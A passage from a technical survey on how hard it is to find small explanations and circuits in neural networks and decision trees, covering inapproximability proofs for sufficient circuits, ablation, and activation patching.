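Barceló and colleagues proved their hardness results for features that are either 0 or 1, but pixels and sensor readings take values in between. A value of 0.5 might change the output of a network designed for zeros and ones and so spoil the match with the formula. To prevent this, Bassan and colleagues add a term for each feature x, equal to its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1:

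d(x) = | |x − 1/2| − 1/2 |.

A few ReLU neurons can compute this. The modified network outputs "yes" if the original output is 1 or if any of these distances is above zero. A non-binary value therefore can't change a "yes", so the only counterexamples to an explanation are binary inputs, as before.

The argument requires that each feature can change from 0 to 1, which is far more than robustness tests usually allow. But restricting the changes to a small radius doesn't make the worst case easier, because the network's first layer can magnify them.

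Real-valued inputs don't make the problem harder than Σ2P either. A real-valued counterexample might have too many digits to write down, but one can instead write down which ReLU neurons are active on it. For a fixed pattern of active neurons, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

### One linear unit and one hidden layer

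A linear threshold unit outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that its smallest robust explanation can be found by ranking the features. Suppose a unit outputs "yes" when

5x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 − 4x4 ≥ 4,

and the input is (1, 1, 1, 0). The sum is 10, so it can fall by 6 before the prediction changes. Releasing x1 can lower the sum by 5, releasing x4 by 4, x2 by 3 and x3 by 2. If we keep x1, the other three can still lower the sum by 9, which is too much. If we also keep x4, the remaining two can lower it by at most 5. So {x1, x4} is a robust explanation, and no single feature is enough, since keeping x1 saves more than keeping any other.

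The same ranking works for a baseline, where releasing a feature changes the sum by a known amount. Random values are harder to handle, because counting the completions that keep the prediction is #P-complete even for a single unit (#P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP). But Barceló and colleagues point out that the count can be approximated as closely as one likes in polynomial time for linear units, though not for networks under standard assumptions.

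One hidden layer is enough to make the smallest explanation hard to find. Any graph can be turned into a network with a feature for each vertex and a neuron ReLU(xu + xv − 1) for each edge (u, v), which outputs "yes" if all these neurons are 0. On the all-zeros input with an all-ones baseline, an explanation is a set of vertices that touches every edge, so finding the smallest one is the NP-hard vertex cover problem. The robust explanations of this network are the same sets, because raising more features to 1 can only activate more neurons, so the all-ones replacement is the worst case.

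The padding construction also fits into a single hidden layer. Keep its neurons for the C clauses and its neuron p for the padding features, drop the second layer, and let the network output "yes" if

1 − (number of false clauses) + C · p ≥ 1.

If every clause is true, the left side is at least 1. If p = 1, the term C · p outweighs any number of false clauses. In all other cases the left side is at most 0. Baseline explanations are therefore hard to approximate within n^(1−ε) even for networks with one hidden layer.

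Barceló and colleagues find that depth affects a different problem, determining how few features one has to flip to change the prediction. This is easy for linear units and decision trees and NP-complete for networks. When they treat the number of flips as a small parameter and limit the number of digits in the weights, the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, assuming a conjecture about the relevant complexity classes. They have no comparable result for smallest explanations, where their hardness proofs already apply to networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

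### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch for its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. People often recommend trees as an interpretable alternative to networks, and Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) give this view some support in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*. They consider nine questions about a classifier and find that all nine have polynomial-time algorithms for decision trees, while none does for multilayer perceptrons or even for random forests, which let many trees vote. One of the nine is finding a subset-minimal robust explanation. For a tree, deleting features one at a time is enough, because checking whether an explanation is robust only requires looking for a leaf with the other label that is still reachable.

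The smallest baseline explanation is also easy to find. Once we choose which features to keep and set the rest to their baseline values, the input follows a single path through the tree. We can therefore take the leaves with the right label and discard those that no mix of original and baseline values can reach. For each remaining leaf, we count the features that must keep their original values to reach it, and we choose the leaf with the lowest count.

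Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest robust explanation is NP-complete even for a decision tree. The problem is still easy to approximate because it is a form of set cover, which asks for the fewest available sets that together cover every element. The elements are the leaves with the other label. Keeping a feature in the explanation covers every leaf whose path requires a different value for that feature, because that leaf can no longer be reached. An explanation is robust exactly when it covers all of these leaves.

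The greedy method for set cover repeatedly takes the set that covers the most remaining elements. For L elements, its cover is at most 1 + ln L times the size of the smallest cover. For a tree with 1,000 leaves of the other label, this bound is about 7.9, regardless of the number of features.

### Why random values are harder in a tree

The greedy argument fails for probabilistic explanations, because an explanation may leave some of the wrong leaves reachable as long as their total probability is small. One can still check an explanation easily by adding up the probabilities of the leaves with the right label. But Kozachinskiy proves that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of n^(1−ε), unless satisfiability has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The running time of such an algorithm, for example n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. Allowing an explanation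 to fail occasionally therefore raises the ratio that can be ruled out for trees from at most a logarithm to nearly n.

The proof for networks does not work unchanged for decision trees. It needs a classifier built from a formula whose satisfiability is hard to decide, but a decision tree is satisfiable whenever it has a leaf labelled "yes", which is easy to check. Translating formulas into trees in polynomial time would therefore decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

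Kozachinskiy instead uses a tree that tests one randomly chosen clause. The tree first reads selector features, whose random values pick the clause, and then reads only the variables in that clause. For m clauses, this takes a number of tests proportional to log m, so the tree has polynomial size. However, a test of one clause can hardly distinguish a formula with every clause true from one with 99% of them true, so the proof needs a problem in which even satisfying most of the clauses is hard.

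A suitable problem is exact hitting set, where each clause has k variables and is satisfied when exactly one of them is true. Venkatesan Guruswami and Luca Trevisan had shown that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some assignment satisfies every clause from those where no assignment satisfies more than half of the clauses.

The input to the tree is all ones. A feature left random stands for a true variable and a feature kept at 1 stands for a false one, so a clause is satisfied when exactly one of its k features is random. The part of the tree that tests a clause also reads an extra feature z. It outputs "yes" if exactly one of the k features is 0, or if all k are 1 and z is 0. With z left random, the probability of a "yes" depends on how many of the k features are random:

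| Random features in the clause | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 7/16 |

The probability is highest when exactly one feature is random, which is when the clause is satisfied. Keeping z at 1 never raises the probability above 1/2.

Keeping some selector features at 1 could still steer the tree towards clauses that happen to be satisfied. To rule this out, Kozachinskiy makes the tree output "yes" immediately if most of the selectors are 0, which happens half the time when all of them are random. Keeping a selector at 1 makes this outcome less likely and lowers the overall probability of a "yes".

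If some assignment satisfies every clause, the right choice of features gives a "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 7/8. If no assignment satisfies more than half of them, every choice of features gives a lower probability, but possibly by only about 1/√(log m). To widen this difference, the final tree runs about log m independent copies of the test and outputs "yes" if the share of positive results is high enough. Running the copies one after another gives the tree a depth of about log² m, so it can have quasi-polynomially many leaves. This is why the theorem needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Without the selectors, the difference would be at least 1/128, so a fixed number of copies would be enough and the tree would have polynomial size.

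The last step is padding, as for networks. This works for trees because an AND of many features is a chain of tests that can be attached to each "no" leaf.

### Explicit lists of examples

The greedy method also works when the task is to explain a prediction relative to an explicit list of examples. The features kept have to distinguish the input from every listed example with a different prediction. Suppose the network outputs "yes" on (1, 1, 1, 1) and "no" on these six examples:

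| Example | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping x1 rules out A, B and C, and keeping x2 rules out D, E and F, so two features are enough. The greedy method starts with x3, which rules out four examples. It then needs x1 to rule out C and x2 to rule out F, so it keeps three features, 1.5 times the minimum. Even with a million examples, 1 + ln L is only about 14.8.

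Simas (2026), in the single-author preprint *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies the broader task of finding the fewest features that determine a system's decision on every allowed input. When the inputs and decisions are listed in an explicit table, Simas obtains a logarithmic approximation ratio from set cover. When the system is given as a compact circuit that accepts every combination of binary values, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio that grows more slowly than Λ/log Λ unless P = NP, where Λ is the length of the encoded problem.

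The preprint includes some machine-checked proofs, but these do not cover its complexity results. The result for circuits is nevertheless easy to make plausible. Take a formula φ(y) and the circuit

v XOR (φ(y) AND (w1 XOR ... XOR wm)).

If φ is unsatisfiable, the output is always v, so that one feature determines it. If φ is satisfiable, every w can affect the output, so at least m + 1 features are needed to determine it. When m is much larger than the formula, the names of the w's make up most of the circuit's description. Each name takes about log m bits, so m is about Λ/log Λ.

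When all combinations of feature values are allowed, this task has only one smallest set of features. It consists of every feature that can change the decision when changed alone, and the only difficulty is finding these features. When some combinations are missing from the list, the task can have more than one smallest set. For example, if only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur and they require different decisions, either feature is enough.

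A good ratio on a list may therefore be for an easier problem than the one a user has in mind. Simas describes a digit classifier that reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen are necessary on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) combinations. Because the classifier is a decision tree, Simas could establish the second number by comparing its leaves instead of checking every combination, a shortcut that isn't available for neural networks in general.

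In the table, n is the number of features, and a ratio is "excluded" if no polynomial-time algorithm achieves it under the stated assumption.

| Kind of explanation | Model | Ratio | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ReLU network | n^(1−ε) excluded | P ≠ NP | Bassan and colleagues; proof by padding |
| Probabilistic | ReLU network | n^(1−ε) excluded | P ≠ NP | Wäldchen and colleagues; Bassan and colleagues |
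| Robust | ReLU network | n^(1−ε) excluded | P ≠ NP | copies of a formula, as above |
| Robust, with a perfect satisfiability solver | ReLU network | n^(1/2−ε) excluded | the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | Bassan and colleagues, from Umans's problem |
| Baseline | decision tree | exact minimum achievable | none | search over leaves, as above |
| Robust | decision tree | exact minimum excluded; 1 + ln L achievable for L opposing leaves | P ≠ NP for the exclusion | Barceló and colleagues; greedy set cover |
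| Probabilistic | decision tree | n^(1−ε) excluded | satisfiability has no quasi-polynomial algorithm | Kozachinskiy |
| Baseline or robust | linear threshold unit | exact minimum achievable | none | Barceló and colleagues for robust; same ranking for baseline |
| Features that determine all decisions | explicit table | logarithmic ratio achievable | none | Simas |
| Features that determine all decisions | compact circuit | anything growing more slowly than Λ/log Λ excluded | P ≠ NP | Simas |

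## What has been proved about finding nearly smallest circuits?

The published proofs for circuits exclude only approximation ratios barely above 1. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, for both local and global circuits, the smallest sufficient circuit of a multilayer perceptron is NP-hard to find and the problem has no PTAS unless P = NP. The theorem doesn't state a ratio, but one can work out that it excludes about 1.0007. For input features, the excluded ratio grows almost as fast as the number of features.

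A circuit here must contain every input and output neuron of the network, and these count towards its size. Hidden neurons outside the circuit contribute 0. An output neuron returns 1 if its total input, including its bias, is positive and 0 otherwise.

### The exact minimum

The exact problem is hard because a network can encode Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another. One input neuron feeds a neuron for each vertex, each vertex neuron feeds the neurons for its edges, and all the edge neurons feed the output. On the input 1, every vertex neuron outputs 1. An edge neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 only if the circuit contains both of its endpoints. The output neuron's bias makes it output 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active. A set of k vertices has that many edges only if it is a clique. For k = 4, the graph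 has a clique exactly when some sufficient circuit has 12 neurons: four vertices, six edges, the input and the output.

On the input 0, all these neurons output 0 no matter which of them the circuit keeps, so the same network shows that finding the smallest global circuit is NP-hard.

This network has four layers, one input and no weight above 1, so the problem is still hard for shallow networks. Knowing that the circuit is small doesn't help much either. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten neurons out of 1,000, and the number grows roughly as the tenth power of the network's size. Unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm that works in general can have a running time where the exponent on the network's size is independent of the circuit's size.

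The global problem is harder still. To show that it is Σ2P-complete, Adolfi and colleagues start from a DNF formula that is true under every assignment and ask how few of its terms keep it true. In (a) OR (NOT a) OR (b), for example, the first two terms suffice. The network has two neurons for each term, which a circuit can keep or drop. It also has three neurons for each variable: one for the variable, one for its negation, and a third that makes the output wrong on some input if any of these is missing. A circuit can therefore save neurons only by dropping terms. If the formula has v variables and needs k of its terms, the smallest global circuit has 3v + 2k + 2 neurons.

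Counting the circuits up to a given size that are sufficient for a given input is #P-complete. Adolfi and colleagues wanted the count because a heuristic search is more likely to find a circuit if there are many. They leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter.

### A network built from vertex cover

The Clique network is of little use for showing that approximation is hard, because any k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons, together with their endpoints, form a sufficient circuit less than three times the minimum size. Adolfi and colleagues therefore use vertex cover instead.

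For example, a star with three edges has a centre joined to three outer vertices. The centre alone is a vertex cover, since it touches every edge. The network for this graph has five layers and uses two kinds of logic gate. A NOT neuron has a bias of 1 and an incoming weight of −1, so it turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. An AND neuron with j inputs has a bias of −(j − 1), so it outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1.

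| Layer | Neurons | Output on input 1 | Output on input 0 | Neurons in the smallest local circuit for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One NOT neuron per vertex | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One AND neuron per edge, fed by its two endpoints | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| One NOT neuron per edge, fed by that edge's AND neuron | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Output, an AND of the layer before | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
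| Total | 12 | | | 9 |

On the input 1, the output neuron needs a 1 from every edge's NOT neuron, so a circuit must keep all three NOT neurons. The proof then assumes that each NOT neuron needs its AND neuron, and that each AND neuron needs at least one of its two vertex neurons. Keeping the centre's neuron is enough for all three AND neurons. Keeping the neurons of the three outer vertices instead would also work, but the circuit would have 11 neurons.

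For a graph with E edges, a vertex cover of k vertices corresponds to a circuit with 2E + k + 2 neurons. The smallest circuit therefore gives the smallest vertex cover.

### Carrying inapproximability over

A nearly smallest circuit does not always give a nearly smallest cover, because most of the circuit's neurons are edge neurons. For example, if the graph has 1,000 edges and its smallest cover has 100 vertices, the smallest circuit has 2,102 neurons. A circuit only 5% larger could contain a cover with 205 vertices, more than twice the minimum.

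An L-reduction limits this loss. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced it in 1991. It translates each instance of one minimisation problem into an instance of another, and translates solutions back, both in polynomial time. There must be constants α and β for which two conditions hold:

- the minimum of the new instance is at most α times the minimum of the original;
- a solution that exceeds the new minimum by e translates back into one that exceeds the original minimum by at most βe.

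If an algorithm solves the new problem within a ratio of 1 + δ, its error is at most δ times the new minimum, so it is at most δα times the original minimum. Translating the solution back multiplies the error by at most β, which gives an algorithm for the original problem with a ratio of 1 + αβδ. Since α and β are fixed, a PTAS for the new problem would give a PTAS for the original.

For the translation from graphs to networks, suppose that no vertex has more than B edges and that the smallest cover has k vertices. These k vertices touch at most Bk edges, and they have to touch all of them, so E ≤ Bk. Keeping both endpoints of every edge is always enough, so the smallest circuit has at most 2E + 2E + 2 = 4E + 2 neurons. This gives

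4E + 2 ≤ 4Bk + 2 ≤ 6Bk,

and hence α = 6B. Since a circuit with a cover of j vertices has 2E + j + 2 neurons, it exceeds the smallest circuit by exactly as much as j exceeds k. So β = 1.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that vertex cover on graphs of bounded degree is hard for a class of optimisation problems called MAX SNP. Arora, Lund and colleagues later proved that no problem that is hard for this class has a PTAS unless P = NP. Finding the smallest local circuit therefore has no PTAS unless P = NP.

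No fixed α would work without the bound on the degree. For example, a star with a million edges has a cover with one vertex, but its smallest circuit has more than two million neurons.

### Circuits for every input

The star's smallest local circuit fails on the input 0. The full network outputs 0, because every edge's AND neuron receives two ones. In the circuit, each AND neuron receives a single 1, from the centre, so it outputs 0. The NOT neurons then output 1, and so does the circuit. To be correct on both inputs, a circuit must contain both endpoints of at least one edge.

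Adolfi and colleagues guarantee this by adding a separate graph that they call a bowtie. It has two central vertices joined by an edge, each also joined to 4E outer vertices that have no other connections. A cover that leaves out one of the central vertices has to include all 4E of that vertex's outer neighbours, which is more than could ever be needed for the rest of the problem. Every sufficiently small cover therefore contains both central vertices. The AND neuron of the central edge then outputs 1 on the input 0, and the circuit correctly outputs 0.

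The bowtie adds exactly two vertices to the smallest cover, but it makes the network much larger. The combined graph has 9E + 1 edges. For the star with three edges, the network grows from 12 neurons to 88, and the smallest circuit grows from 9 to 61. The same calculation gives α = 42B and β = 1, so the problem of finding the smallest global circuit has no PTAS either unless P = NP.

The bowtie network has one input neuron, so it has only two possible inputs. Checking a global circuit on two inputs is easy, so someone with a perfect satisfiability solver could find the smallest circuit exactly. The proof therefore doesn't show that approximation stays hard with such a solver, even though the exact global problem is Σ2P-complete.

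### Neurons that fire without any input

Both vertex cover proofs depend on a convention about which sets of neurons count as circuits. A NOT neuron has a bias of 1, so it outputs 1 even if the circuit leaves out every neuron that feeds it. In the star's network, the input, the three NOT neurons for the edges and the output neuron produce the right answer on the input 1. This circuit has five neurons instead of nine, and none of them represents a vertex. For any graph, the same choice gives a circuit of E + 2 neurons, which anyone can find without solving vertex cover.

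The paper's main text describes sufficient circuits as "connected end-to-end", which would rule out the five-neuron set. But elsewhere the paper calls a circuit a "possibly end-to-end" subgraph, and the definition in the appendix only requires the circuit to keep all the input and output neurons. Under that definition, the vertex cover proofs fail. The global version fails too, because 33 neurons are enough on the bowtie network for the star, instead of 61.

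The proofs require every neuron in the circuit to lie on a path from the input whose connections all have non-zero weight. If the circuit only had to contain one such path, NOT neurons off that path could still fire on their own. Zero-weight connections have to be excluded because the appendix treats all neurons in adjacent layers as connected, so a single vertex neuron and a single AND neuron would otherwise link everything to the input.

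This restriction matters because researchers who prune a network usually set activations to zero and leave the biases in place. The five-neuron set would pass their test.

The theorem does not need the convention, though, because a simpler network without NOT neurons also proves it. In this network, each vertex has a hidden neuron that copies the single input, and each edge has its own output neuron, which is fed by the edge's two endpoints with weight 1. On the input 1, every output is 1. The definition forbids a circuit to drop output neurons, so a circuit preserves these outputs exactly when it contains at least one endpoint of every edge. The hidden neurons of a sufficient circuit therefore form a vertex cover. With k hidden neurons and E edges, the circuit has E + k + 1 neurons. For the star, the smallest circuit has 5 of the network's 8 neurons.

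On the input 0, every circuit has all outputs equal to 0, so the same network covers the global case without the bowtie. The L-reduction works as before, with α = B + 2 and β = 1. The only drawback is that the network has many outputs, which the definitions allow.

The other proofs are not affected. In the Clique network no hidden neuron can fire without input, and in the Σ2P proof the only neurons with a positive bias take their input directly from the input neurons, which a circuit can't drop.

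### How large a ratio is excluded?

The vertex cover networks can't be used to rule out large approximation ratios, because an algorithm that simply returns the whole network already achieves a small one. Each vertex outside a smallest cover has at least one edge (isolated vertices can be left out from the start), and no two of these vertices share an edge, so there are at most E of them. In the five-layer network, returning the whole network therefore adds at most E neurons to a minimum of more than 2E, which gives a ratio below 1.5. In the simpler network with many outputs, the same argument gives a ratio below 2.

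To find a ratio that the theorem does exclude, we need a specific hardness result for graphs of small degree. Chlebik and Chlebíková (2023), in *Inapproximability results for bounded variants of optimization problems*, prove one for three-dimensional matching. The task is to choose as many triples as possible from a list so that no two share an element. This is NP-hard to approximate within any ratio below 95/94, even if every element occurs in exactly two triples.

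This can be restated as a vertex cover problem. Each triple becomes a vertex, and each element becomes an edge joining the two triples that contain it, so every vertex has at most three edges. A permitted choice of triples is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and the remaining vertices form a vertex cover.

Suppose there are n triples and the best choice contains i of them. The graph has at most 1.5n edges, so the smallest circuit in the five-layer network has at most

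3n + (n − i) + 2 = 4n − i + 2

neurons. If we pick triples one at a time and discard those that overlap with our picks, each pick costs us at most three others. So i is at least n/4, and the smallest circuit has at most 15i + 2 neurons.

If an algorithm has a ratio of 1 + δ, its circuit has at most about 15δi more neurons than the smallest circuit, so the choice of triples we read off from it falls short of the best by at most the same amount. If δ were below 1/(15 × 95) = 1/1,425, the shortfall would be less than i/95 on large instances, which would beat the ratio of 95/94. So no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio below about 1.0007 unless P = NP. For the network with many outputs, the same calculation gives a threshold for δ of 1/855, or a ratio of about 1.0012, for both local and global circuits.

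If the smallest circuit has a million neurons, a ratio of 1.0012 allows about 1,200 extra ones, few enough that interpretability researchers would not object. The theorem leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could always get within 1% of the minimum, or within a factor of 2.

Harder versions of vertex cover don't improve the bound in these networks. *Inapproximability of Vertex Cover and Independent Set in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2011) shows that the ratio that can be excluded for vertex cover approaches 2 as the degree d of a graph grows, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved hypothesis about the difficulty of certain constraint problems. But a higher degree also means more edge neurons. If every vertex has d edges, the five-layer network has (d + 1)n + 2 neurons, and its smallest circuit has at least (d + 1/2)n + 2, because a cover needs at least half of the vertices.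 The whole network is therefore at most 1.143 times the size of the smallest circuit when d = 3, and at most 1.005 times when d = 100.

### Additive errors

An algorithm might guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum. Adolfi and colleagues list this among the guarantees they rule out for sufficient circuits. They prove such a result in their appendix for a question about ablation, but give no separate proof for sufficient circuits, although a standard copying argument supplies one.

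Suppose an algorithm always finds a circuit with at most five more neurons than the minimum. Take six separate copies of a graph and build one network from all of them, with an output neuron for each edge. The algorithm's circuit contains a vertex cover of all six copies with at most five extra vertices in total, so in at least one copy the cover has no extra vertices and is a smallest vertex cover of the graph. Picking the smallest of the six covers solves vertex cover exactly, which is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP. The same argument works for an error of 100 neurons with 101 copies.

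The ratio of 1.0007 rules out a fixed error, since an error of five neurons is less than 0.07% of the minimum once the minimum exceeds about 7,100 neurons. The copying argument relies only on the hardness of finding a smallest vertex cover, which is much easier to prove than the hardness of approximating one. Neither argument applies when the size of the smallest circuit is capped at a fixed number, such as ten neurons, because trying all sets up to that size takes polynomial time.

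### Why the ratio for features doesn't carry over

The padding construction rules out approximation ratios close to the number of features, so it is worth trying on circuits. The adapted network has a single input neuron in front of the padding network, and each feature becomes a hidden neuron that copies the input. Removing such a neuron sets its feature to 0, as the zero baseline does.

The problem is that a circuit can also drop the neurons that check the formula. A circuit could keep only three hidden neurons: one for a clause, one for a variable that makes this clause true, and the one that combines all the clause neurons. It would then output "yes" whether or not the formula is satisfiable, because the neurons that check the other clauses are gone. An explanation can't drop neurons, because it only selects features and leaves the network intact.

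A proof for circuits therefore has to make the checking neurons indispensable. The vertex cover networks do this, but every indispensable neuron adds to the circuit's size, whether the instance is easy or hard. In the translation from three-dimensional matching, where vertices have at most three edges, a gap of about 1% between two matchings shrinks to less than 0.1% between two circuits. The gap doesn't shrink this way for features, because the neurons that check the formula don't count towards the size.

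One could try to make the choice of vertices account for more of the circuit's size, for example by replacing each vertex neuron with a long chain of neurons that passes on its signal only if the circuit keeps them all. There seems to be no published proof of a larger ratio for sufficient circuits in multilayer perceptrons, either by this approach or by any other.

A problem from neuroscience is hard to approximate even within a much larger ratio. A degenerate circuit is a set of neurons that can produce a behaviour when all the others are silenced. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) shows that finding a degenerate circuit within a factor of c · log N of the smallest size is PSPACE-hard, where N is the number of neurons and c is a constant. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, including all of NP and Σ2P.

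That result can't transfer directly to multilayer perceptrons. For them, the local search is in NP and the global search is in Σ2P, so neither can be PSPACE-hard unless PSPACE collapses to NP or Σ2P. A logarithmic ratio for sufficient circuits would need a different proof.

It is therefore unknown how large a ratio can be excluded for sufficient circuits. The lower bound is about 1.001, while the trivial algorithm returns the whole network, which may be thousands of times larger than the smallest circuit.

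## Are ablation and activation patching queries also hard to approximate?

Ablation and activation patching queries are also hard to approximate, and the proofs rule out far larger ratios than the 1.001 known for sufficient circuits. Adolfi and colleagues rule out every constant ratio for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, and their networks are enough to rule out a logarithmic ratio too. For ablation, clamping and patching, a padding argument rules out N^(1−ε), where N is the number of neurons. This works because only the neurons a researcher intervenes on count towards the size, so the neurons that check the formula or graph don't add to it.

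### The four problems

- Ablation: find the fewest neurons whose removal changes the output.
- Clamping: find the fewest neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value. Clamping at 0 is the same as zero ablation.
- Patching: given two inputs x and y, find the fewest hidden neurons whose activations on y, copied into a run on x, produce the network's output for y.
- Necessary circuit: find the smallest set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.

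Ablation and clamping cannot be applied to output neurons. The local versions of the queries concern given inputs. In the global versions, ablation and clamping must change the output on every possible input, patching in activations from y must make the network produce its output for y on every input x, and a necessary circuit must overlap with every circuit that is sufficient on all inputs.

A necessary circuit can be larger than the smallest ablation set. Suppose three neurons p, q and r all have the value 1, and the network outputs "yes" if p + q − r is at least 1. Removing p lowers the sum to 0 and changes the output, so the smallest ablation set has one neuron. But p alone and q alone are each sufficient circuits, so a necessary circuit has to contain both.

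### Patching on a path of six vertices

The proof for patching starts from dominating set, the problem of choosing the fewest vertices of a graph so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour. On the path a–b–c–d–e–f, the smallest dominating set is {b, e}.

The network for this graph has four neurons per vertex and one output neuron, 25 in all. Each vertex has an input neuron and a hidden neuron that copies it. Its AND neuron takes as input the copies for that vertex and its neighbours, and its NOT neuron negates the result. The output neuron is an AND of all the NOT neurons. Let x be all ones and y all zeros.

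| Neurons | Run on x | Run on y | Run on x with the copies of b and e patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Six copies | 1 | 0 | 0 for b and e, 1 for the rest |
| Six ANDs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Six NOTs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching b alone would leave the AND neurons of d, e and f at 1, and the output would stay 0. Patching an AND or NOT neuron directly covers only one vertex, and patching that vertex's copy covers at least as much. Any k patched neurons therefore yield a dominating set of at most k vertices, and the two minimums are equal.

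(The formal definition has every neuron outside the patched set keep its activation from x. Read literally, this would freeze the AND and NOT neurons and the patch would have no effect. The proof lets later neurons recompute their values, as researchers do in practice.)

The smallest patch has two neurons, and the other 23 don't count toward its size. A dominating set twice the minimum size corresponds to a patch twice the minimum size, so the ratio stays the same. With vertex cover, the edge neurons made up most of the circuit and shrank the gap.

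For dominating set, that ratio is logarithmic. Chen and Lin (2015) recount in *The Constant Inapproximability of the Parameterized Dominating Set Problem* that a greedy algorithm achieves about ln n on graphs with n vertices, and that Dinur and Steurer proved no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve (1 − ε) ln n unless P = NP. The network has N = 4n + 1 neurons, so ln N is only about 1.4 larger than ln n, and patching is therefore hard to approximate within (1 − ε) ln N.

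The published proof for global patching has a mistake. It gives the hidden copies a bias of 1 and ignores the input, so that they output 1 for every x. They then also output 1 for y, so patching changes nothing. The global result can be proved using the original network unchanged. Switching inputs from 1 to 0 can only turn AND neurons off, so a patch that works when x is all ones works for every x.

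### Padding makes the ratio much larger

The greedy algorithm limits how strong an inapproximability result we can prove by reducing from dominating set, but patching in general is harder than dominating set. In other networks, patching an extra neuron can undo the effect of patching the earlier ones, so we can try the padding construction again.

Let one input neuron feed a set of hidden neurons, one for each variable of a formula and one for each padding feature. These feature neurons are all 1 on input y = 1 and all 0 on input x = 0. Patching some of them sets those features to 1 and leaves the rest at 0, exactly as in the proof for baseline explanations.

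The obstacle is that someone could patch the neurons that check the formula. Patching the one neuron that computes the AND of the padding would produce a "yes" immediately. To prevent this, we build many copies of the checker, all reading the same features. For a formula with C clauses, each checker has C clause neurons that fire when their clause is false, a padding neuron p, and a result neuron

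ReLU(number of false clauses − C · p).

The result is 0 if the formula is true or the padding is complete, and positive otherwise. The network outputs "yes" only if every checker's result is 0.

For example, a construction with ten variables, 40 clauses, 1,000 padding features and 1,000 checkers has 43,012 neurons. If the formula is satisfiable, patching at most ten variable neurons gives a "yes". If it is unsatisfiable, any patch with fewer than 1,000 neurons leaves some checker untouched and some padding feature at 0, so that checker blocks the "yes". An algorithm with an approximation ratio below 100 would tell these cases apart, so a ratio of ln N, about 10.7 here, would be more than enough.

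With n variables and n^c padding features and checkers, the excluded ratio is n^(c−1). The network has about C · n^c neurons, and C is at most a fixed power of n for formulas with three literals per clause. Written as a power of N, the ratio therefore has an exponent that approaches 1 as c grows. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest patch within a factor of N^(1−ε), for any ε > 0. This also covers the global problem, because the only inputs are 0 and 1 and patching is trivial when x = y.

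The same construction works for ablation and for clamping at 0. The feature neurons have a bias of 1 and don't depend on the input, and the checkers treat a removed feature as true. The construction doesn't work for sufficient circuits, because the 42,000 neurons in the checkers would count towards the circuit's size.

### Ablation, clamping and necessary circuits

The published proofs for ablation and clamping use the dominating set network without the layer of copies. A bias holds each vertex neuron at 1, and removing the neuron or clamping it at 0 turns off the AND neurons that take it as input. Because the network's output does not depend on its input, the local and global problems have the same answer.

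For necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues reduce from the hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set in a collection. For example, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} need two elements, such as 2 and 3. The network has a neuron for each element and an AND neuron for each set, and it outputs 1 if any AND neuron fires. A sufficient circuit therefore contains the AND neuron for at least one set and the neurons for all of that set's elements. If a group of hidden neurons shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, replacing each AND neuron in the group with an element of its set gives a hitting set no larger than the group.

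The definition needs a small correction. Every sufficient circuit must contain the network's output neurons, so a single output neuron counts as a necessary circuit. The problem makes sense only if the necessary circuit can contain only hidden neurons, a restriction that is implicit in the proof.

Dominating set is a special case of hitting set in which each set consists of a vertex and its neighbours, so the logarithmic ratio also holds for necessary circuits. The padding construction doesn't apply directly, because a sufficient circuit may leave out the neurons that check the formula.

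| Problem, local and global | Every constant ratio excluded by Adolfi and colleagues, unless | Larger ratio excluded, unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | FPT = W[1] | N^(1−ε) |
| Clamping | FPT = W[1] | N^(1−ε) |
| Patching | FPT = W[1] | N^(1−ε) |
| Necessary circuit | P = NP | (1 − ε) ln N |

Adolfi and colleagues describe their constants as additive errors in the main text, but their appendix proves the results for ratios. These results also rule out any fixed additive error d, because a set with at most d extra neurons is at most 1 + d times the minimum size.

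They also sketch a proof that allowing randomness or rare failures doesn't help. Under several widely believed conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm solves these problems on all but a few inputs or with high probability, and no algorithm that is always correct runs in polynomial time with high probability.

### Small sets and shallow networks

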